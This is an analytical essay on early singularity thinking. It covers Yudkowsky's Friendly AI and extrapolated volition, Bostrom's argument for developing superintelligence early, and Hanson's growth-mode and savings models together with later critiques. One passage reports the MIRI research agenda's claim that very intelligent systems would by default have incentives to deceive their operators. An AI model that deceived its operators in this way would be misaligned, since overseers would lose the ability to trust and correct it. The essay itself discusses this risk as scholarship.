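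In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a mailing-list message from June 2002, he explained that he had wanted a strategy that would work whatever he could imagine going wrong. A month earlier, a member of the list had compared goal systems to the weather and doubted that anyone could study their stability in advance. The member suspected that the real study would begin only when there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on. *Re: supergoal stability* replied that the comparison fails because an AI, unlike the weather, makes choices, and its makers need to understand the intelligence they are creating. An AI that chooses to keep its goals may be more stable than the weather, but it can keep them only if it correctly predicts the effects of its own redesigns, and experiments would be a good way to test those predictions.

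### What Yudkowsky later rejected

By 2004 Yudkowsky judged that his first attempt at the theory was "not even close" to right. He had invented "silly names" for ideas that already had standard names, because he knew the mathematics but not the vocabulary. He still aimed for an AI that people can correct, and still held that its programmers should not dictate morality to everybody else. He mainly replaced his account of what a Friendly AI should do.

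In 2001 Yudkowsky had assumed that a Friendly AI should fulfill people's requests and prevent anything from happening to them against their will. In the extreme case, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space, and harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Three years later he was no longer sure that it would be good to rule out every unwanted effect of one person on another, since this might also remove much that is valuable in human life. He also worried that an AI that gave a baby whatever the baby wanted might never let it grow into a human adult. And a world built only on individual wishes would have no way to revise its basic rules if the programmers had chosen them badly.

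The replacement is based on what Yudkowsky calls a person's "volition", which is what they would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The AI acts on these wishes only where they agree strongly enough, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Its first task is to work out what humanity would want instead of this plan, so the plan could lead to its own replacement.

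He thought the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, because steering it would amount to taking over the world. If they disliked the result, they could start again with a different method, but he allowed them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

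Critics asked what would happen if most people were still selfish after this extrapolation. Yudkowsky admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. His refusal is consistent with his distrust of programmers, but it leaves the minority with little protection beyond the Last Judge. He also left open how to build the system, and reported that his thinking had moved on within two days of writing the essay.

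He also divided the problem differently. He now thought that keeping a well-specified goal intact while an AI modifies itself was "relatively straightforward" in theory, and that the hard part was finding a way to specify goals that would not automatically kill everyone. His confidence about the first part was premature. Years later, his institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* still treated it as an open challenge to design an agent that reliably pursues any given set of objectives, and this challenge had the most questions that researchers could already work on. The agenda also listed the challenge of designing agents that tolerate human error, because very intelligent systems would by default have incentives to deceive their operators.

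### Whether to hurry

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no one could enforce a decision not to build superintelligence. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe it could give up AI. He expected a failed attempt at a ban to give the lead to countries and groups that ignored it and were less likely to care about Friendliness. Although he no longer believed that every singularity would be good, he still thought the better policy was to speed up Friendly AI so that it arrived before other dangerous technologies.

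Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in 2003, recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of superintelligence. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both, and the total risk is 28%.

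The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But suppose that building it early carries a 40% risk, and that more years of work on its goals would cut this to 20%. Waiting would then be safer, with a total risk of 36% including the danger of facing nanotechnology first. The case for building superintelligence early therefore depends on how quickly people can learn to build a Friendly AI, which neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky could estimate.

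## What explosive economic growth would require

Yudkowsky's argument for Friendly AI begins with a takeoff too fast for anyone to correct. Hanson had already asked what it would take for a whole economy to speed up that dramatically. He gave his answer in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published in June 1998, three months before the discussion of Vinge's essay. In that paper, he used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid economic growth.

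Hanson noted that over the last few centuries, world population had doubled roughly every 70 years and consumption per person every 35. Computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, and many enthusiasts expected the rest of the economy to catch up with that pace. He concluded that no single new technology was likely to bring this about quickly, though all new technologies together might do it in about a century and a half.

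### Capital, savings and returns

To an economist, capital is anything that helps make the things people want. A factory is capital, and so is a musician's skill. People can use capital to make something they enjoy now, such as a concert, or to make more capital, such as by training another musician. The share used to make more capital is the savings rate. The rate of return is how fast capital used this way grows. If 100 machines can make 10 more in a year, on top of replacing those that wear out, the return is 10%.

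Growth depends on good projects to invest in and people willing to save. Technology determines which projects are available. If investors start with the best ones, each further project returns a little less than the one before.

Human nature determines how much people save. Hanson assumed that people discount the future by about 3% a year, so a benefit 23 years away, about one generation, is worth half as much as the same benefit now. He thought evolution had produced this rate, because a child shares only half of a parent's genes. People who expect to be richer later also have less reason to save, so they need a higher return to save when consumption is growing fast.

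In equilibrium, the least profitable project anyone undertakes returns just enough to attract the savings it needs. Over a wide range of savings rates, a slightly higher return brings out much more saving, so better technology mainly raises the savings rate and hardly changes the return. The supply curve for savings turns steep once people are investing nearly as much as they ever will. Further improvements in technology then raise returns and make the economy grow much faster.

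### Four equations

Hanson's model uses these quantities, with his values for 1995:

- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person (2% a year), and *n* is the growth rate of population (1.4%).
- *p* is the discount rate (3%).
- *a* is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (about 1).
- *s* is the savings rate, after allowing for wear and tear (34%).
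- *A* is the total return on the worst project that anyone undertakes, including any benefit to other people (10%).
- *i* is "internality", the fraction of the total return that the investor gets (50%, which Hanson called a somewhat arbitrary guess). It is below 100% if, for example, rivals can copy an invention.
- *r* is the market rate of return, which is what the investor gets (5%).

Four equations connect them:

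r = p + a g

r = i A

g + n = s A

A = A(s)

The first gives the return that savers demand. The second divides the total return between investors and everyone else. In the third, total consumption grows faster if people save more or if capital is more productive. The fourth means only that the return on the worst project depends on how much people invest. Hanson did not specify the form of this relationship, since it depends on technology.

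To combine the first three, set the two expressions for r equal, which gives i A = p + a g, and replace g with s A − n. Then i A = p + a s A − a n, and so

A = (p − a n)/(i − a s).

Putting this back into g = s A − n gives

g = (s p − i n)/(i − a s).

For 1995, the first formula gives 1.6%/0.16, or 10%. The second gives (1.02% − 0.70%)/0.16, or 2%, as it should. The paper prints a different expression for g, s(p − n)/(i − a s), which gives 3.4%. When a is 1, that is the growth rate of total consumption, g + n, not consumption per person. The paper also reverses an inequality, since the supply curve has the shape Hanson describes when p is greater than a n, not less. Neither error affects his argument.

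With the other values held at their 1995 levels, the formulas show how suddenly the curve turns:

| Savings rate s | Total return A | Market return r | Growth per person g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 47.5% | 64% | 32% | 29% |
| 49.5% | 320% | 160% | 157% |

As s approaches 50%, the value of i, the formulas go to infinity. Hanson drew three conditions for very fast growth from this, taking a as 1:

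1. Investments must on balance benefit people who did not invest in them, so that i is below 1.
2. The savings rate must be very close to i.
3. The worst project that anyone invests in must have a very high return.

Population must also grow more slowly than about 3% a year, which was roughly twice the actual rate at the time. The first condition matters because the savings rate cannot exceed 100%. If i were 1.2, meaning that investors gained partly at other people's expense, even that rate would give growth of only 6.6% per person.

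Savers' own choices would satisfy the second condition, which *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes as a need for fine-tuning. When a equals 1, the equations require (i − s)A to equal p − n, which was 1.6% in 1995. If new technology raised A to 100% and kept it there however much people invested, savings would rise until the gap between i and s was only 1.6 percentage points. The third condition, that very good projects do not run out before savings reach that level, is therefore the hard one to meet.

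### Races to be first

Hanson argued that a few spectacular projects would not be enough to make an economy grow fast if the worst ones remained mediocre, because investors would compete away most of the extra return before anyone received it.

Few people own the right to a future project. Suppose that a new kind of product would earn 5% a year if a firm started on it now, but 20% if everyone waited ten years for technology to improve. A firm that waits will probably find the market taken, so if 5% is the going rate, some firm will start now and no one will earn the extra 15 points. Hanson's real-world example was Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments. But firms had earlier competed openly for that position, and they had tried harder because they could foresee its value.

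This is also why the third equation can use the return on the worst project for all projects. If racing lowers the return on every project to about the market return, the best and worst projects earn about the same. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may then have no effect on growth, if investors anticipated it. To raise growth in the slow part of the curve, a technology has to create many more projects worth doing.

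The argument is weaker when firms don't expect an opportunity and so cannot race towards it, or when a firm has a secret or a strong patent and can wait for the best moment. Hanson said that lasting property rights would amount to a lower i, which would then vary more with the savings rate, but he did not work out how large the effect would be.

### Slow inputs

A technology with very broad uses also faces bottlenecks, because nearly all production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialized labor, ways to sell the product and permission from regulators. Hanson argued that if one input improves more slowly than the others, it limits the growth of the whole process. In 1998, computer hardware was rapidly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not. Even if generating electricity had become almost free, the effect would have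 been minor at first, because consumers paid mostly for transporting it.

A bottleneck limits growth more when other inputs are poor substitutes for the slow one. Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited output of one task raises total output by only 11%. Unlimited output of nine raises it tenfold, and the tenth task then sets the limit. If the tasks are somewhat better substitutes, with an elasticity of 1, the slow task slows growth without capping it. Nine tasks growing at 35% a year and one at 2% would give overall growth of about 32%. Hanson's general statement about bottlenecks is therefore true only if substitution is difficult enough.

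Economists still disagree about this in 2026. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks, and call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

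*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar case for AI research. It estimates from past AI progress that fully automating this research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottlenecks emerged. Hanson doubted that this kind of condition would hold, and faster progress in AI is not the same as faster growth in world output.

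In a comment published with Hanson's paper, Billy Brown argued that a slow-growing economy could still make everybody rich, because nanotechnology might cut the price of a car to a few pennies while official output grew only modestly. Brown conceded after Hanson replied that a rapid fall in the price of most goods would show up as rapid growth, and that the question was whether nanotechnology could cause such a fall.

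### The date of 2150

Hanson used estimates of past growth to work out where the world economy had been on the supply curve. He measured its position by s/i, which reaches 100% where the curve goes to infinity. By the second and third equations, s/i equals (g + n)/r, so he could calculate it without knowing i. The last row applies the same method to 2024. World population grew by 0.96% that year, according to *Population Growth for World* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Output per person, which can stand in for consumption, grew by about 1.9%, based on FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*.

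| Year | Countries in data | Growth per person g | Population growth n | Market return r | s/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | over 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |
| 2024 | world | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 58% |

From 1825 to 1995, s/i rose by about a fifth of a percentage point a year. If that linear trend continued, s/i would reach 100% around 2150, which is the basis for Hanson's estimate of a century and a half. Growth would remain moderate for most of that time. If population kept growing at its 1995 rate, growth per person would reach 5% around 2055 and 13% around 2105.

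Bostrom had announced the paper to the Extropians list in *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (1998) and asked for comments. In his own comment, he pointed out that the line rested on only three data points, not counting the one for 1750, which Hanson called very crude. He asked how much the date would change with different parameter values.

The estimated date depends heavily on the assumed discount rate and risk aversion. The same straight-line method gives a date of about 2060 with a discount rate of 2% and about 2245 with a rate of 4%. If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, savings need to reach only half of i, and the date is 2007. The rows also cover different sets of countries, so part of the rise may come from the changing sample.

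Bostrom also suggested that people might save more because saving had become safer. A saver in 1750 could lose everything to a monarch or die of plague before spending the money. Hanson agreed that this made sense and that his simple model left it out. He did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic", and said he had offered it mainly to show where the economy had been on the curve. He was already working on a different model, a sum of exponentials fitted to a much longer history.

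Since then the trend has reversed. The straight line would have put s/i at about 74% in 2024. One year is a noisy measure, but growth per person would have had to be 3.4% for s/i to match its 1995 level of 68%, mostly because population growth has slowed. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes world growth as roughly constant since about 1900, after the feedback loop between population and technology ended.

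The returns in the table are also hard to confirm. The 5% for 1995 is plausible. *Long-Term Real Rates of Return* summarizes nearly 150 years of data from 16 advanced economies and reports average returns of 7% for shares, 8% for housing and 2.5% for government bonds. But real interest rates in those data peaked around 1880, 1930 and 1990, whereas Hanson's inferred return rises at every step from 1750 to 1995.

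### If machines can be workers

The equations treat all capital as one kind, so they cannot show a bottleneck directly. Hanson was doubtful about any single technology because he expected the unspecified curve A(s) to fall too quickly as people invested more. One reason it falls is that factories can multiply faster than the people who work in them. If machines doubled every year while the workforce grew by 1.4%, most of the new machines would soon stand idle.

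A machine that can do a person's job removes this limit, because factories can make the workers too. It would also be useful in almost every industry, as Hanson's third condition requires. If capital, including machine workers, could produce its own equivalent in a year, and good uses for it did not run out, A would be 100%. With the other values as before, investors would receive 50%, people would save 48.4%, and consumption per person would grow by 47% a year, doubling about every 18 months.

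Ordinary human savers would be patient enough to finance explosive growth if technology offered the returns. A discount rate of 1% instead of 3% would raise growth only from 47% to 49%. Risk aversion matters more, since a value of 2 would cut growth to 23.5%, but that would still be explosive.

Even with machine workers, land, raw materials and regulatory approval would remain on Hanson's list of slow inputs, and any of them could lower A again. The savers might also be machines that owned property and made exact copies of themselves. Hanson's reasoning about the discount rate would not apply to them, because he derived the rate from the genes that parents share with children. If those machines counted as part of the population, n would soon pass the limit of 3%, and the formula for fast growth per person would no longer hold.

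Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be broadly useful enough to cause a singularity. But he thought Hanson's model might not apply to it, because property rights might be unenforceable and there might no longer be many competing agents. Hanson agreed that both technologies could be very widely useful. He was more skeptical that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to advanced ones, so he was fairly confident that many competitors would remain.

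He told the Extropians list on 27 September 1998, in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, that he was not denying that explosive growth could happen. Three days later, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he announced his own model with machine workers, in which growth could rise at least tenfold.

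## History as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson based his forecast of 2150 on a straight line through a few dates between 1825 and 1995, but his next model covers two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he argued that the human economy has spent nearly all of that time growing at one of three typical rates, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each of the first two modes lasted until a much faster one overtook it. If another mode overtakes industry in the same way, the world economy might double every few weeks. Hanson revised the paper several times up to October 2000, and the forecast changed with the revisions.

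### Two million years of world product

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so Hanson started from a series compiled by the economist Brad De Long. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) multiplied the economist Michael Kremer's estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. Most other authorities gave similar population figures, but De Long warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

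Estimates of income per person went back only to 1820. Between then and the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of yearly world income per person, in 1990 dollars, went with one more percentage point of population growth. De Long used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth, so his figures for the years before 1820 provide no separate evidence about production.

He also adjusted for new goods, estimating that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so people could choose from roughly four times as many kinds of goods. He "somewhat arbitrarily" counted this as a fourfold rise in output per person since 1800. For the year 1000, the adjustment cuts income per person from $494 to $133, which gives a world product of $35 billion for 265 million people. It raises annual growth after 1800 by about 0.7 percentage points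 and leaves earlier growth unchanged.

Hanson used De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced its figures for earlier dates, which came from a single source published in 1960, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. This left him with 54 data points. On these figures, population doubled about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and about every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, when it reached four million. The two rates are close, so an exponential fits the hunting era well. But the fit rests on only three data points, and the genetic study behind the newer estimates found only that exponential growth could not be rejected.

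### Two ways to join the modes

Hanson first fitted a sum of exponentials, and needed four terms for a good fit. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but the fourth has a doubling time of 58 years and matches no obvious way of life. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

So he tried a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. If x is the size of the old mode and y the size of the new one, the combined economy is

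(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution form. It is an ordinary sum when a equals 1. Hanson preferred this formula, which needed only three exponentials.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Speed-up over previous mode | World product added, in doublings | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of four exponentials** | | | | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 2^7.2 | 8.7 | |
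| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 2^8.1 | 7.5 | |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 2^3.9 | 3.2 | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 2^1.9 | over 6.3 | |
| **Three exponentials, joined by the formula** | | | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 2^7.3 | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2^7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 2^7.2 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The speed-up for hunting is measured against the growth of animal brains, which Hanson treated as an earlier mode. The largest animals had doubled in mass about every 70 million years since the Cambrian explosion some 550 million years ago, and brains had also grown relative to bodies. Together these trends doubled the size of the largest brain about 16 times, once every 34 million years.

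The value of a determines how long a transition takes. The growth rate of the combined economy is always an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by xᵃ and yᵃ. If a is large, a mode that is only a little bigger than the other gets nearly all the weight. If a is close to 0, the weights stay nearly equal even when one mode is far bigger. (Hanson wrote that growth rates add when a is 0, but in fact the combined rate approaches their simple average.)

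For farming, a is 2.4, which means farming mostly replaced hunting. Hanson thought this made sense because the two competed for land and labor. Farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of its own doublings. For industry, a is 0.094, which means the old and new modes mostly helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, or 68 doublings, to make the same rise, from about 1806 to 2234.

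Hal Finney, who had commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998, read an earlier version of the paper that gave 2019 instead of 2020, and found the date hard to believe. Replying to Hanson in March 2000, he asked whether the world's farms could still be producing more than its industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when the American stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double. Hanson answered that in the middle of a transition the economy grows only half as fast as it will at the end, so the model implied a doubling time of about 15 years.

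In the formula, x and y are not amounts of output. If they were, two modes of size 1 would add up to an economy of size 2. The formula instead gives about 1.3 with the value of a for farming and about 1,600 with the value for industry. The date when one mode overtakes the other therefore reveals very little about what people were producing.

By May 2000 Hanson was suggesting that much of the non-farm economy also belonged to the old mode, and that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. His evidence was that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took about a century to double, and that the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He called this evidence weak, and it is, because counts of scientific activity grow at many different rates, so anyone looking for a doubling time between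 6 and 15 years will probably find one.

### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. In the three-mode fit, the earlier speed-ups were roughly 144, 152 and 246 times. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each of these gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67 million-fold in a year.

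Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but it depends on the fit he used. The four-term fit has a current doubling time of 15 years and includes two much smaller speed-ups. Dividing those 15 years by each speed-up in the fit gives doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years.

Forecasting the date was harder. One method assumes that industry will remain dominant for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. Farming was dominant for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings. Industry would need 48 years for that many, which gives a date of about 2067, counting from 2020. The same method gives 2075 using the number of doublings for hunting and 2120 using the number for animal brains.

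Hanson's other method estimates the date of the next transition from how much each mode added to world product. With the three-mode fit, hunting and farming give 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, and animal brains give 2072. The four-term fit gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Because the dates span two centuries, he could say little more about the timing than "within the next century".

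He also worked out what a transition might look like if it first became noticeable in 2041. Growth that year would be only 6% faster than before, so a rate of 5% would become 5.3%. But by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If the new mode complemented industry as closely as industry complemented farming, its weight would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years.

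### From years to weeks

The early forecasts were milder. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list on 5 June that the economy might move to a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the September version of *The Economics of Science Fiction* gave the same range, which agrees well with the four-term fit.

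In September 1998, as *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* records, Finney took the paper to suggest a doubling time of two years within a few decades, and perhaps an even more dramatic change a few years later. In October 1999 he put the doubling time at perhaps one to two years, followed soon by one of weeks and then by a singularity, by which he meant a specific time when change becomes fundamental and irreversible. Hanson replied that after roughly four modes it was presumptuous to project dozens more, but "probably safe to project one or maybe two".

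By spring 2000, the predicted range for the economy's doubling time had changed to weeks. On 22 March, Hanson (2000) wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that "we should expect" growth that fast within the next century. The three-mode formula, which has no small speed-ups after the start of farming, had replaced the plain sum.

The March version still had one small speed-up, in prehistory. It used De Long's older population figures, and to fit them Hanson needed two stages of hunting, the second only about 11 times faster than the first. If the next speed-up were that size, the economy would double about every seven months. On 12 April, Hanson announced new prehistoric figures, which he could fit with only one stage of hunting, and added animal brains as the mode before it. Every mode was now more than a hundred times faster than the last. He had a good reason to prefer the newer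 genetic evidence, but the pattern is neat partly because of decisions he made in those three weeks.

Hanson's confidence fell as his forecast became more extreme. In April he wrote that the world was "likely" to see the new mode, and in May that it "may" see one. In the latest version he measures the new doubling time in days, and in its abstract he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode might appear within the next century.

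### How the forecasts have done

Hanson tested both fits by predicting growth from 1900 to 2000 using only data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold in De Long's series, while the four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth and the three-mode formula 22-fold. The three-mode fit did worse mainly because it put the change to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was close to the later estimate. Hanson concluded that these models predict growth rates better than dates.

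The 35-fold figure is impressive, but Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the twentieth century, so it was not a blind prediction. The result also depends on the adjustment for new goods, without which De Long's figures show a 19-fold increase. De Long was writing in 1998, so his figure for 2000 was itself a projection.

The years since 2000 are a fairer test. Continuing the four-term sum from 2000 to 2019 gives growth in world product by a factor of 2.4, and the three-mode formula gives 2.7. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that world product doubled. Extending De Long's allowance for new goods would raise this to about 2.3, which is close to the four-term figure but well below that of the three-mode formula, Hanson's preferred version.

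The gap between the model and actual growth has widened since then, because growth has so far slowed instead of rising as the model predicted. World output grew by about 3% in 2025 and is growing at a similar pace in 2026, a doubling time of some 23 years. Even with the allowance for new goods, the rate is below 4%, while the three-mode formula gives 5.7% for 2026, and rising. In September 2001, Finney read the model as implying that the doubling time would fall from about 20 years to about 6 over the next few decades. He overstated the speed of the transition, since the formula gives a doubling time of about 11 years for 2050, but he was right that the paper made a forecast people could check.

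A transition around 2025 to a doubling time of one to two years, or growth of at least 41% a year, would have fitted Finney's earlier summaries, but it has not happened either. The June 1998 forecast still has more than twenty years to run, and the forecast for "the next century" has longer. One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that a prediction with such a distant deadline is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it will be dead by then. In Hanson's model, a new mode would be almost invisible until shortly before it took over, so slow growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against one in 2041.

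### Few cases and thin evidence

Even if every speed-up comes from the same distribution, as Hanson assumed, three examples show very little about the fourth. A new draw has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of three earlier ones, so the range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has a 50% chance of being right if the assumption holds, and less if the assumption is in doubt. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, though it considers Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

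The list of cases is also partly a matter of choice. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not a kind of world product, but he included it because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. The link is plausible, but it would also justify including earlier conditions for human life. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson later compared the growth of brains with that of the distance between galaxies, which had doubled about three hundred times more slowly.

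A more serious weakness is that the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson inferred from the way growth had been speeding up. In De Long's series, world product grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, at up to 5.7% a year, which doubles it in 12 years. By the 1990s the rate had fallen to 4%. If industry's real doubling time is 15 years or more, the same speed-ups imply a next doubling time of roughly three to five weeks or longer. That would still be astonishingly fast, so the error affects the dates more than the general picture.

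The evidence for farming as a separate growth mode has also been challenged. TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming non farming prehistoric people* describes a radiocarbon study that found hunter-gatherers in one region of North America growing as fast as farming societies in Europe. If that was typical, something other than farming sped up population growth, perhaps something that affected foragers and farmers alike. Hanson's growth modes could still hold, since his curves depend on growth rates and not on what he called each mode. But the sharp transition, which he explained by farmers and hunters competing for land and labor, would need a different explanation.

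Growth within a mode may not be exponential either. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages. For the distant past, Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, suggests a series of straight lines, each with a different yearly gain. This still looks like a sequence of modes, but a quantity growing in a straight line takes longer to double each time, so a mode in productivity would have no single doubling time to compare with another mode's.

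### Hyperbolic growth instead

These objections leave open the possibility that there were no modes, and that growth simply sped up as the economy got bigger. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world product took to double each time after the year 0, using De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. These times look more like a gradual acceleration than a jump from one constant rate to another. The next two doublings took longer, at 20 years and more than 20 years.

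Hanson had tried a hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted to population. His best one went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of exponentials and 1.7% for the three-mode formula. These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of world product. They cannot be errors in world product itself, because De Long's figure rises 2.5-fold between 1000 and 400 BC, and a smooth curve that doubles every 860 years has to miss one of those dates by about a fifth.

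The comparison is also uneven, because Hanson's two models each have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman pointed out that hardly anyone in this field, including Hanson, had systematically measured how well a model fits. He argued that without a stated theory of the random errors, any curve "fits", even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses.

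The hyperbola's great advantage is that it comes with a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A larger population has more inventors, and everybody benefits from each invention. If better technology then supports more people, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size. Kremer's tests on world population supported this for most of history. He also found evidence about the cause, which a curve fitted to world totals can't provide, by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

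Roodman, who worked for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gives a small example of how the loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, it adds its output to every input, so the inputs first double to two. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation, each input grows from two to six and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. If technology stayed constant, output would only double each generation.

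Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned this idea into a statistical model. World product y follows

dy/dt = s y^(1+B),

with random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, that carry forward into later growth. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Fitted to world product since 10,000 BC, B comes out at 0.55, give or take 0.05, so an economy ten times larger tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69. That last number assumes that the equation is correct, so nobody should treat it as a real probability.

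The model's past errors give two reasons to doubt it. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, much as Hanson's modes would suggest. Since 1990, output has instead been lower than the model predicted four times in a row. If output were on a smooth path to infinity in 2047, its growth rate would be 1/B divided by the years remaining, or 8.7% in 2026. That is nearly three times the actual rate and further off than either of Hanson's fits.

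Coefficient Giving attributes the slowdown to the fall in birth rates from about 1880, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it means keeping the mechanism and dropping the forecast, at least until something other than people can invent. Roodman does not expect infinite output either. New ideas take time to spread, and when he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated explosion became a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable.

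Ben Garfinkel, who tested the proportional version of the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, considered Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative. But he thought that if growth was not hyperbolic, it was more likely to have been irregular within each era, with a rough upper limit on how fast anyone could grow. Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce them. He also pointed out that a long enough sequence of modes leads to a singularity anyway. If each mode lasts eight doublings and runs 150 times faster than the last, the industrial mode lasts 50 years, the next four months and the one after that about 20 hours. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 51 years. Hanson avoids this result only because he declines to project more than one or two modes ahead.

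Hanson offered two rough explanations for why modes begin. A new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either would explain why each mode added a similar amount to world product before the next appeared. But his equations contain no such threshold. In the four-term sum, industry has been doubling every 15 years since the beginning, which would make it worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar in the year 1. That is too small to be a sector of an economy, so the curve describes industry's growth only after some unexplained event started it.

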